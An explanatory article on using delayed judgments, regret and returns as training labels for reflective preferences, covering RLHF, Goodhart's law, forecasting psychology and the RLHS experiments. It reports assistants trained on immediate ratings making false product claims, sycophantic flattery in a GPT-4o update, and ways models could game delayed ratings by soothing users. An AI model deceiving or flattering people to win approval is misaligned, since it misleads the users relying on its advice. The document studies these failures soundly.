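# Hindsight judgments, regret and delayed feedback as training labels for what people prefer on reflection

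## What is a hindsight label, and what is it meant to measure?

A hindsight label is a person's evaluation of an interaction or decision, given after they have learned some of its consequences, that a developer uses to train an AI system. It might be a satisfaction score in a survey a week later, a statement of regret, or the return of a purchase. Most training on human feedback instead relies on immediate approval, which is a rating, click or choice that people give during an interaction or right after it, before they know its consequences. Immediate approval can differ from a person's reflective preference, which is what they would want after adequate information and careful thought. Nobody can observe a reflective preference directly, so a hindsight label serves as a proxy for it.

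A customer asks a shopping assistant which television to buy and says it must have 8K resolution. The assistant recommends one and falsely assures him that it does. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows a language model making this claim after training on immediate ratings. The case might run as follows, with made-up dates.

| Time | What happens | What a developer could record |
|---|---|---|
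| Day 0 | The customer reads a clear, confident answer | A thumbs-up or a satisfaction rating |
| Day 0, later | He buys the television | The purchase |
| Day 3 | It arrives and the picture looks good | A score in a delivery survey |
| Day 7 | He tries an 8K film and finds that the set can't show it | A complaint, a second rating, a statement of regret |
| Day 10 | He decides whether to send it back | A return, or no return |
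| Day 90 | He needs a laptop | Whether he comes back to the assistant |

The day 3 delivery survey comes later than the thumbs-up but is hardly a better measure of the advice, because the customer still doesn't know the one fact that matters. Waiting helps only if the relevant consequence becomes apparent in the meantime.

### How ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for using such ratings to change a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect preference data, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns any answer a single number for its quality. Finally, the language model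 writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model.

A simple formula usually connects the choices to the numbers. If answers A and B have scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the model assumes that a person prefers A with probability

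$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. They now combine RLHF with other methods after a model's initial training, including ones that reward answers a program can verify. According to Lambert, RLHF is mainly used for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

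This recipe doesn't require people to give their judgments at any particular time. A developer can replace the day-0 rating with a day-7 rating without changing anything else, which is a large part of the appeal of hindsight labels.

The problem with day-0 ratings has occurred in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a small trial before release had seemed to like the updated model, but it flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and that the user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Because the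 update combined these changes, we can't tell from this case how much of the damage came from the thumbs ratings.

### Goodhart's law

Such failures are examples of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A proxy can closely track what it is meant to measure in ordinary cases and still fail once training selects for the highest scores, because the answers with the highest scores are more likely to be overrated.

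*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a small example in which a model can give one of three answers. Two are common, each appearing 49% of the time, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but it also has a superficial feature that raises its reward. The reward gives 60% weight to true acceptability and 40% to the superficial feature. It looks fine on everyday answers, because it ranks the 0.9 answer above the 0.6 answer and the bad one rarely appears. But the bad answer has the highest reward of the three, so hard optimisation moves the model towards it. In the television case, the rare answer would be the confident false claim about 8K.

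How far the target suffers depends on the kind of error in the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, begin with the mildest kind, where the proxy equals the true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. When both follow bell curves, a proxy score one point above average predicts a true value above average by only

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

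of a point. If the noise varies as much as the true value, half of each apparent gain is illusory. The gap between proxy and target widens as optimisation goes on, yet the target itself keeps rising.

In their experiments, they used a large reward model as a "gold" standard in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised language models against the small ones. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For one method, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the best-scoring, the gold score fitted the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. That curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Simple bell-curve noise can't produce a fall, so there must be another cause. *Take Goodhart Seriously*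 (2025) discusses one possibility: if extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, selecting the highest scores mostly selects errors, and further optimisation can become useless or harmful. Because the gold standard was itself a model, the curves show how one learned score becomes a worse guide to another, but not where human satisfaction would peak.

A hindsight label is also a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it. The case for using one is that its errors may be smaller, or harder for a model to exploit.

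### Why the target has no answer key

Lambert contrasts "Who is the president of the United States?", which a grader can look up, with a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which has no answer to look up. For the poems, one can at least ask people which they like. A reflective preference is harder to check, because it is a fact (if it is a fact at all) about what someone would want under conditions that never occurred. It is unclear how much information the person would need or how long they should think. Different stopping points might give different answers, and thinking may itself change the person. Lambert also reports more basic doubts: preferences drift with experience, people have preferences about their own preferences, and some behavioural economists treat preferences more as a tool for modelling behaviour than as something people have.

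Nobody can therefore score hindsight labels for accuracy against a list of correct reflective preferences. Experimenters get round this by assigning the preference. Liang and colleagues told their participants what to want, such as 8K resolution, and could then compute a "true utility": −1 for buying a TV without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any TV with the feature divided by the price paid. This standard is exact only because the experimenters decided in advance what the customer wants, which a developer doesn't know about real users.

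### Why a later judgment might come closer

The simplest reason is that on day 7 the customer knows whether the television plays 8K films, which he could not check on day 0. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of small models that learn from their users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result.

Another reason is that people who judge later don't have to predict how things will turn out. A rating at the end of a conversation about what to buy is partly a prediction of how the purchase will turn out and partly a prediction of the person's own future feelings, which is called affective forecasting. This is central to Liang and colleagues' argument. They define the foresight value of an interaction as the benefit the person expects, given their beliefs when it ends. The assistant helped to form those beliefs, so training on this value rewards it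 for raising expectations, whether or not it improves the purchase. Their hindsight value replaces the person's beliefs with outcomes drawn independently of what the assistant said. For example, a false claim that a television has 8K can raise the first rating, but it doesn't change the television's actual resolution, which is what hindsight value takes into account.

Time may also weaken temptation, so someone who clicked on impulse may see the click differently the next morning. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, list temptation, habit and settling for a good-enough option among the reasons people's choices are imperfect guides to their welfare.

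These reasons to expect a gain in accuracy depend on assumptions. Liang and colleagues assume in their formal argument that the customer's underlying preferences are fixed, so a conversation can mislead him about televisions but can't change what he wants from one. A later self can also be right about what happened without having any special claim to overrule the earlier one.

### Kinds of hindsight label

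Hindsight labels differ in whether the outcome was real or simulated, whether the person states a judgment or simply acts, and how long the delay is.

| Label | Outcome | Form | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up survey | Real | Stated | Days to months |
| Regret that a user mentions in a later conversation | Real | Stated, without prompting | Until the user happens to write |
| Returned product or cancelled booking | Real | Behaviour | Days to weeks |
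| Retention (whether the user comes back) | Real | Behaviour | Days to months |
| Rating after reading a model's account of what happened next | Simulated | Stated | Minutes |
| Keep-or-return choice about a pretend purchase | Simulated | Behaviour | Minutes |

Simulated hindsight is a rating that an evaluator gives after seeing an outcome that a model generated, rather than living through a real one. It is quick, and evaluators don't have to live with a bad purchase. Liang and colleagues distinguish partial hindsight, which reveals only some of the outcome, from oracle hindsight, which reveals all of it. Their study with human participants collected several labels in sequence. People chatted with an assistant, decided whether to buy an item and rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone rated again, and buyers chose to keep the item or return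 it.

Politeness affects what people do less than what they say. *Learning through Discernment* proposes, as a direction for future work, that models learn from purchases, returns, edits, repeated requests and cancellations, since a polite user who has given up will still not buy. But actions can be hard to interpret. A customer may keep a television because the box is gone, or come back to a shop's assistant because the shop offers no other. Some decisions also leave no action to record. Uğurel and Yabe point out that a buyer can often return a product, while a diner who crossed town for a poor meal can't recover the evening. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns against treating such measures as interchangeable. A person who asks a chatbot for advice more often has changed how they use it, but whether they are better off needs a separate measure.

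Stated regret needs interpreting too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, counts a user's regret as evidence about the AI only when the user links the regretted action to the AI's influence. "I'm so stupid" does not count on its own, because the user may be describing an old habit.

Delay is the feature with the clearest theory. Liang and colleagues prove that the more steps of the aftermath an evaluator sees, the less the unseen consequences can matter. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, then with no hindsight the unseen consequences could shift a comparison between two policies by up to 9 times the range of a single step's reward. After ten steps the limit is about 3 times that range, and after fifty it is below 0.05. On this account, a longer delay is always better, provided the evaluator takes in the whole aftermath correctly, as the proof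 assumes. In practice, people forget what happened and stop answering surveys.

### Other uses of "regret" and "hindsight"

In psychology, decision regret is distress or self-blame at the thought that another choice would have turned out better. In machine learning's bandit problems, where an algorithm chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, regret is the total reward the algorithm loses by not always choosing the best option, whether or not anyone feels distress. Uğurel and Yabe use a third quantity, the difference in value between the best available activity and the recommended one, which a user might never notice. Liang and colleagues base their "regret rate" on whether buyers return the item.

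Several training methods have "hindsight" in their names without using hindsight labels. Hindsight experience replay, a technique from robotics, takes a failed attempt and relabels it as a success at whatever goal the robot did reach. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2024) fine-tunes a model on its own outputs paired with feedback written as sentences. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to its reply before and after it sees the user's next message. That message may be a complaint about the reply, but it usually comes too soon to reflect the results of acting on the reply.

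### Sorting the errors

It helps to write a hindsight label as reflective value plus the things that could push it off:

$$H = V + e_{\text{memory}} + e_{\text{luck}} + e_{\text{adaptation}} + e_{\text{influence}}$$

Here $H$ is the label and $V$ is how good the interaction was by the person's reflective preference. The equation is a way to separate the problems, not an established model. Adding the errors is a simplification, since they can overlap and affect one another, and $V$ may not be a single number.

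The television case can illustrate each term. By the time of the survey, the customer half remembers the conversation and may believe he doubted the 8K claim all along. This would be hindsight bias, which means overestimating how predictable an outcome was once one knows it. If the assistant had recommended a sound set and a rare fault had ruined it, marking down the advice for that bad luck would be outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result when the result adds nothing about what the decider could have known. The customer might also get used to the lower resolution and report that he is content, though the set never did what he asked. Philosophers call a want that has adjusted to a person's options an adaptive preference, and satisfying one may not show that the person benefited. Influence includes the case where the assistant persuades him that 8K was never worth having.

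These errors affect training differently. Random errors unrelated to what the assistant said largely cancel out over thousands of customers. Adaptation tends to shift everyone's ratings in the same direction, so a larger sample doesn't remove it. Influence is probably the most worrying under Goodhart's law, because the assistant can cause it. If soothing disappointed buyers raises their late ratings, training on those ratings will teach the assistant to soothe them.

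A developer also sees $H$ only when the person answers. Some people drop out between a first measurement and a later one, which is called attrition. If the people who answer differ from those who don't in what the survey measures, the result is nonresponse bias. Interviews in *Feedback by Design* (2026) give some reason to expect this with AI systems, because participants described giving up on feedback once an assistant "gets basic things wrong more than twice". Only a handful of users said this, but if they are typical, the people with the worst experiences are among the first to stop answering, and the remaining labels will overstate how good the advice was.

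## How well do people predict what they will later be glad of?

People can usually tell whether an event will please or upset them, but they tend to overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Psychologists call this error the impact bias. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of car buyers who overestimate how much lasting pleasure a new car will bring, and who might do better to spend the money on something else. A rating that a customer gives before a product arrives is partly a forecast of how they will feel about it, so this kind of error is a reason to ask again later.

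### Break-ups, tenure and an election

In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues compared how people expected to feel after an event with how people said they felt afterwards. Three of their studies used real events. In one, 194 students who had never had a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one. In another, 33 assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in the ten years after a tenure decision, which settles whether an academic gets a permanent post. In the third, voters leaving a Texas polling station in 1994 predicted how happy they would be a month after their candidate for governor won or lost. Everyone rated happiness from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

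| Event | Average forecast | Average report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up, two months on | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Missed tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Missed tenure, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Candidate lost, one month on | 4.07 | 5.33 |
| New relationship, about six months on | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Got tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Candidate won, one month on | 4.90 | 4.40 |

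People overestimated how long setbacks would hurt. Students who had recently been through a break-up were about as happy as students who had never had one.

The famous tenure study has reports on the first five years from only seven people who had missed tenure. The break-up and tenure studies also compared forecasts from some people with reports from others, and the two groups may have differed. For example, the people who mind break-ups least may have the most of them. The election study avoids this problem because the same voters made the forecasts and gave the later reports, although the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57. Studying outcomes that people can't choose also avoids it. *Location, Location, Location* (Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) does this, and reports that students mispredicted how satisfied they would be with housing assigned by a university lottery.

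The results for good events were much weaker. When Gilbert and colleagues pooled their three studies, the average effect was a correlation of about 0.4 for bad events and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good ones. This matters for hindsight labels because people who approve of advice are mostly predicting that it will lead to something good. From these studies alone, one might conclude that such predictions are roughly right.

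Home buyers provide better evidence of excessive hope. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2020) uses surveys that follow the same people over time to compare their forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with the satisfaction they later reported. Buyers were more satisfied after moving into their own homes, but the long-term gain was smaller than they had predicted. According to the abstract that Neuroscience News reprints, the published version narrows the claim of overestimation to buyers for whom the purchase was a main reason for moving.

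### Why forecasts go wrong

One cause of wrong predictions is focalism, the tendency to think about the event in question and forget everything else that will be going on. In Wilson and Gilbert's example, a football fan predicting how he will feel after a big win pictures the game and leaves out the work deadlines that will soon occupy him. Similarly, someone choosing a television may not consider how rarely they will think about picture quality a month later.

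People also overlook their own ability to cope. They find reasons why a lost job wasn't worth having, or why the person who turned them down was a poor judge. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the psychological immune system, and the failure to allow for them immune neglect. They tested this by staging a rejection. Women students answered questions into a microphone to apply for a $25 job trying out products. Half believed that one business student would decide alone, using questions of doubtful relevance. The others believed that three business students would hear answers to relevant questions, and that all three had to agree to reject an applicant. Every applicant then received a rejection letter.

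Before the letter came, applicants in both groups expected that ten minutes after a rejection they would be about two points less happy on a ten-point scale. Those rejected by the panel of three were actually 1.26 points less happy, and those rejected by the single judge were as happy as before. An unfair judge is easier to dismiss than a fair panel, but the applicants didn't foresee that this would affect how they felt. Focalism can't easily explain the result, because almost nothing else happened in those ten minutes.

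A different kind of error arises when people choose in one bodily or emotional state for a time when they will be in another. Psychologists call this a hot-cold empathy gap, where "hot" covers states such as hunger, fear and sexual arousal. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. The employees chose a snack that they would receive in a week's time, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Some made this choice just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. These are the shares who chose crisps, nuts or a chocolate bar over fruit:

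| | Snack due after lunch | Snack due late in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Chose after lunch | 26% | 56% |
| Chose late in the afternoon | 44% | 78% |

People did allow for how hungry they would be, since the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose by 30 percentage points or more when the snack was due in the late afternoon. But their hunger at the time of choosing also raised it by about 20 points, though it should have been irrelevant. Similarly, a rating that a user gives an AI in the middle of an anxious or angry conversation may partly measure the anxiety or anger. For example, someone who asks for help with a furious resignation letter may rate the draft highly while angry but think worse of it once calm.

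A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again, this time a snack to eat immediately. Of those who had planned to have fruit, 82% of the hungry ones and between 62% and 69% of those who had just had lunch took something unhealthy instead. Of those who had planned on an unhealthy snack, at most 8% in any group switched to fruit.

Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people who chose while hungry, for a time when they would be hungry again, were asking their future selves for self-control they weren't willing to exercise themselves, like a smoker who promises to quit after one last cigarette. They don't count this as another failed forecast, because these people could tell from their appetite what they would want later.

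A simple model shows how a preference can reverse with no mistake about the future. Suppose people count benefits in the present at full value and multiply all later benefits by a factor $\beta$, here 0.5. In Read and van Leeuwen's example, a healthy option yields 25 units of benefit when a person receives it and 200 afterwards, while an unhealthy one yields 100 and 100. At the moment of eating, the values are

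$$25 + 0.5 \times 200 = 125 \quad \text{(healthy)}, \qquad 100 + 0.5 \times 100 = 150 \quad \text{(unhealthy)}.$$

When both options lie in the future, the factor applies to everything:

$$0.5 \times (25 + 200) = 112.5 \quad \text{(healthy)}, \qquad 0.5 \times (100 + 100) = 100 \quad \text{(unhealthy)}.$$

A person plans to take the healthy option and then takes the unhealthy one. The later choice is the impulsive one, and many people would say the earlier choice better matches what they want on reflection. So a developer who waits a week gains nothing if the new judgment comes at a moment of temptation. It helps to collect the judgment away from the temptation, either before or after the event.

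### A dispute about wording

Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the impact bias comes from how researchers word their questions. Researchers ask voters how happy they will be in general a month after losing an election, which makes them think about the election. A month after the loss, researchers ask only how happy they are in general. Voters may have taken the first question to mean how they would feel when thinking about the defeat. If so, the two answers are about different things, and the gap between them isn't evidence of a bad forecast.

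Gilbert and colleagues had already given two answers to this objection in 1998. First, they had asked people to predict their general happiness, so forgetting that other things would be on their mind was a real mistake, known as focalism. Second, they found the bias even minutes after an event, when nobody could have forgotten it, as with the job rejection. Wilson and Gilbert replied to Levine and colleagues in a 2013 paper, *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*.

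The second answer is stronger, because how people feel in general ten minutes after a rejection is nearly the same as how they feel when thinking about it. The first answer, even if correct, is less useful to a developer, who will usually ask about the television or the advice and not about happiness in general. If people are bad only at predicting their overall mood, their ratings on the day may be better than the impact bias suggests. The home buyers' forecasts don't settle this either, because they were about overall life satisfaction. Experiments are more relevant when people predict how much they will like a particular thing and then rate that same thing.

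### When people prefer what they will like less

Most preference training uses only judgments of which of two answers is better, so a forecast that exaggerates the difference can still produce the right label. Forecasts that put the options in the wrong order do more damage. The assistant professors expected a gap of about 2.5 points between getting and missing tenure in the first five years. The reported gap was about half a point, but the averages were in the order they expected.

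*Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) found that people did not foresee that being able to reverse a choice would make them like what they chose less. Harvard students learned to take and develop photographs, and each made two prints and gave one up. Some students had several days in which to swap, while for others the choice was final. Over the following days, students whose choice was final grew fonder of the print they had kept than students who could still swap did. Only one student asked to swap. Other students, asked to predict how much they would like their prints, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

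Students who knew that their choice was final might have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment in which people picked one of two art posters and learned only afterwards whether they could exchange it. Those who couldn't exchange their poster raised it by an average of 0.7 places in a ranking of nine, while those who could showed no such rise. Yet when Gilbert and Ebert described both versions to a new group, most people preferred the one that allowed exchanges.

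The groups were small, with 25 students giving later ratings in the photography experiment and 29 in the poster experiment. The objection about wording mostly doesn't apply here, though, because forecasts and later ratings used the same questions about the same prints or posters. Training an assistant on people's up-front choices between the two versions would teach it to offer the one they ended up liking less.

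This doesn't mean that the assistant should steer people towards final sales. Gilbert and Ebert point out that trying something before committing to it can reveal a lot, and a customer whose television lacks 8K is better off being able to return it. Their result also makes returns harder to use as hindsight labels, because being able to return a product may itself make people like it less.

### Using one person's report to predict another's

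People might predict their own enjoyment better by asking someone who has already had the experience. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) reports two experiments with undergraduates, one about a five-minute speed date (25 participants) and one about an evaluation by peers (88 participants). Students predicted their reactions more accurately when they knew only how another student had reacted than when they had information about the event. Both the participants and independent judges believed that information about the event would lead to more accurate predictions. According to Time, people still preferred to rely on their own predictions after seeing how poor these had been.

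This is encouraging for hindsight labels, because training always uses some people's judgments to shape advice for others. When the customer finds on day 7 that his television can't play 8K films, it is too late to help him, but his label may help the next buyer.

How far it helps depends on how much people's tastes differ. Suppose each person's enjoyment of an experience is a shared average plus a personal difference with variance $\sigma^2$, and that these differences are independent. If we predict one person's enjoyment from the average report of $n$ others, the expected squared error is

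$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The error is $2\sigma^2$ with one report and approaches $\sigma^2$ as the number of reports grows. Other people's reports are more accurate than a person's own forecast whenever this error is smaller than the forecast's squared error. This model is only an illustration, but it suggests why a stranger's report could work so well for a speed date. The students came from similar backgrounds and had little information on which to base their own forecasts.

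The conditions are less favourable for much of the advice people seek from an AI system. Whether to leave a job depends on savings, family and temperament, so $\sigma^2$ is large and a thousand other people's labels may be of little use in predicting what the person asking will be glad of. A model can reduce the problem by learning from people in similar circumstances, if it has information about the asker's circumstances. The experiments also concerned enjoyment shortly after a brief event, which is very different from whether someone is glad, a year later, that they moved city.

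### What a bad forecast doesn't prove

When a forecast and a later report disagree, these psychologists count the forecast as wrong. That is reasonable for their question, because the forecast was about the later feeling and the report is the best available evidence of it. But a hindsight label is a proxy for what the person prefers on reflection, and the later rating could also differ from that preference.

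Gilbert and colleagues argue that a case can be made that nobody is in a position to correct people who say candidly how they feel in general at this moment. But they argue that people may be wrong about how they feel about something in particular, because they may hold several conflicting beliefs about it and report whichever comes to mind first. A label about a piece of advice is a judgment about something in particular, and it also depends on remembering the advice.

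In the election study, supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, were asked before the vote how good a governor her opponent, George Bush, would be. They gave him an average of 2.93 out of 7 and expected to give him the same score if he won. A month after his victory they gave him 3.60. He hadn't yet taken office, so nothing he had done as governor could have changed their minds. They mispredicted their later rating, but that rating was not necessarily a better judgment of Bush.

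## Does training language models on simulated hindsight improve their advice?

Training on simulated hindsight improved advice in experiments by Liang and colleagues, who trained small language models to advise shoppers, diners and people choosing online courses. The trained models gave fewer false answers, and people who tried one of them made better choices. But a language model supplied all the training feedback, and the advice mostly depended on one fact that anyone with the product details could check. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about advice on jobs, money or health.

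Liang and colleagues released the method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in January 2025 and published it in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026.

### From a conversation to a training label

In the shopping version, each training example takes six steps.

1. **Set-up.** A program picks one of ten product types and makes up three products, each with a price and eight features. It also gives the customer a requirement, such as 8K resolution. The assistant sees all the features, while the customer sees the prices at most.
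2. **Dialogue.** A language model plays the customer and asks the assistant about the products.
3. **Decision.** The simulated customer reasons in writing, then buys A, B, C or nothing.
4. **Outcome.** A language model acting as a "world model" simulates what happens next, for example whether the television turns out to have 8K.
5. **Rating.** The simulated customer goes through this with the assistants of two shops and picks the more satisfactory service. The two conversations and the verdict form a preference pair.
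6. **Fine-tuning.** A learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to favour the kind of answer that won.

Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training pairs for each kind of advice. They also trained comparison models without step 4, so the simulated customer chose between the shops before learning anything about the outcome. They call this comparison RLHF, although no human supplied the ratings. In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B played the customer in both conditions and served as the world model. The assistants were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

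They tried two main algorithms for the last step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) follows the method described earlier, in which a reward model scores new answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the fixed set of pairs directly, without a separate reward model, to make each winning answer more likely and each losing answer less likely than under the original model.

### Why hindsight removes the reward for a false claim

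The argument for the method compares the foresight and hindsight values introduced earlier. Let $s$ be the facts about the world, such as which televisions have 8K, and let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what they go on to buy. $U(s,z)$ is how well things then turn out for them. The two values are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\,[U(s,z)].$$

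The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the possible facts. The foresight value weights those facts by the customer's beliefs $b$, which the assistant has just helped to form, while the hindsight value weights them by the world model $W$, which does not take the conversation as input.

The paper's utility measure shows the difference. Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and wants the cheapest option that has it (the prices are made up).

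| Choice | Has 8K? | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | $800 | −1 |
| B | Yes | $1,000 | 1,000/1,000 = 1 |
| C | Yes | $1,250 | 1,000/1,250 = 0.8 |
| Nothing | | | 0 |

If the customer thinks that A has 8K with probability $p$, they expect buying it to be worth

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1,$$

because A would be the cheapest suitable set if it did have 8K. A false claim that raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.95 raises this expected value from −0.6 to 0.9. The customer leaves pleased, and training on that reaction makes the claim more common.

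If the world model gives A a 5% chance of having 8K, buying A is worth −0.9, whatever the assistant said about it. The false claim lowers the score, but only by leading the customer to buy A. If the world model gives B a 95% chance of having 8K, an honest answer that leads the customer to buy B is worth 0.9.

The world model doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. As long as it gives A less than a 50% chance of having 8K, buying A scores worse than buying nothing. Liang and colleagues tested a weaker world model by replacing Llama-3.1-70B with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B. With PPO, average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, compared with −0.71 for the model trained on immediate feedback.

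Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model give the assistant no incentive to distort the facts, because the errors don't depend on what it says. This is true for any given purchase, but the errors do depend on what the customer buys. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that extended warranties usually pay for themselves. An assistant that gets more customers to buy warranties will then score higher, and if exaggeration sells warranties, training will reward exaggeration. This is another case of Goodhart's law, with the world model's forecasts as the proxy. Liang and colleagues expect the method to improve as world models become more capable, which seems likely for ordinary mistakes but less clear for a blind spot that training can exploit.

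The argument also depends on the simulated customer acting as a real one would, and on the rater understanding the outcome and weighing it properly. It relies, too, on the earlier assumption that the conversation doesn't change what the customer wants.

The proof in the paper's appendix gives the limit described earlier on how much the unseen future can matter, and applies it to an idealised rater who sees a set number of steps and prefers the better outcome more reliably when the difference is bigger. If such a rater sees enough of a real aftermath, their choices come close to those of someone who sees all of it. The proof doesn't show that a simulated aftermath is accurate enough to stand in for a real one.

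### Results with simulated customers

These are the results for Llama-2-7B as a shopping assistant. Both measures have a maximum of 1 and a minimum of −1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The average utility was −0.71. Only a purchase that fails the requirement scores below zero, and it scores −1, so at least 71% of these customers must have bought something unsuitable. On average, these customers would have done better to buy nothing, yet most of them gave the assistant the top rating.

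Hindsight training raised utility to 0.18. Even a perfect assistant would average less than 1, because in some scenarios none of the three products meets the requirement. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern when it recommended restaurants and courses. Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight training raised utility.

With immediate feedback, PPO did more damage than DPO. This may be because PPO keeps generating new answers and training the model to favor those with higher scores, which gives it more chances to find answers that the reward model scores too highly.

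### Real people and pretend purchases

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to try two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with DPO on immediate feedback and the other on simulated hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used each version. Participants chose questions from a short menu, such as ones about the required feature or the price, and read answers the model had generated in advance.

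| Average result | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned the item) | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with the two assistants; the difference of 0.05 is well within what chance would produce with 100 people in each group. After they learned it, satisfaction with the hindsight-trained assistant was more than a point higher than with the other. The later ratings therefore reflected a difference in the quality of the advice that the first ratings did not.

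The strong pressure towards false claims came from the simulated customers, and might have been weaker if real people had supplied the training ratings. Roughly equal ratings give a model no incentive to be honest and little incentive to lie, so this doesn't quite show that human feedback teaches models to deceive.

The strength of this evidence also depends more on the ten scenarios than on the 200 participants. Liang and colleagues report p-values as small as 4 × 10⁻⁹ from t-tests on individual ratings. But people who used the same assistant in the same scenario were reacting to the same model's answers about the same products, so their ratings aren't independent tests of the model. Comparing scenarios is more cautious. The assistant trained on immediate feedback made false claims in 80% of them, and the assistant trained on simulated hindsight made them in none. If this means eight scenarios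 out of ten, all eight would favor the same assistant by chance about once in 128 times. The improvement is therefore probably real, but ten scenarios are too few to estimate its size precisely.

Returns are also a rough measure of bad advice. The hindsight-trained assistant made no false claims in these scenarios, yet 23% of its buyers returned what they bought. Some may not have asked about the required feature, and others may have objected to the price. Nobody spent money on a television or lived with it afterwards, so returning one cost nothing.

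### Effects on other tasks

Training on shopping conversations also changed how the models did on unrelated tests. TruthfulQA asks questions that tend to draw false answers from language models. Models trained on immediate shopping feedback did worse on it than the original model, and hindsight-trained ones did better. HaluEval, which asks a model to detect made-up content, gives a sense of the size of such changes. These are the shares of correct answers for Llama-3-8B:

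| Task | Original model | After immediate feedback | After simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| Summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |

Hindsight training raised the original model's scores by one to four percentage points. All these scores are low for a yes-or-no test, where guessing would get about half right if the two answers were equally common. Immediate feedback had a clearer effect, lowering scores by seven points on two of the tasks.

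Liang and colleagues also report gains on TrustLLM, a set of tests for problems such as made-up facts, sycophancy and privacy. One test is about whether particular uses of personal data are acceptable. The correlation between the model's answers and the test's reference answers was 0.615 for the original model, 0.603 after training on immediate feedback and 0.664 after training on simulated hindsight. GPT-4 scored 0.634.

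A model that learns to make false claims in a shop may therefore become less truthful elsewhere. But these tests have known answers and don't involve advice, so they can't show whether the hindsight-trained model would give better advice when nobody can look up the answer.

### What the customer never finds out

In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing new before rating the assistant a second time. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a customer that none of the televisions has 8K. The customer leaves without buying B and scores 0 instead of 1, but never finds out about the mistake, so they have no reason to change their rating. An assistant trained on such ratings would be penalized very little for wrongly sending people away.

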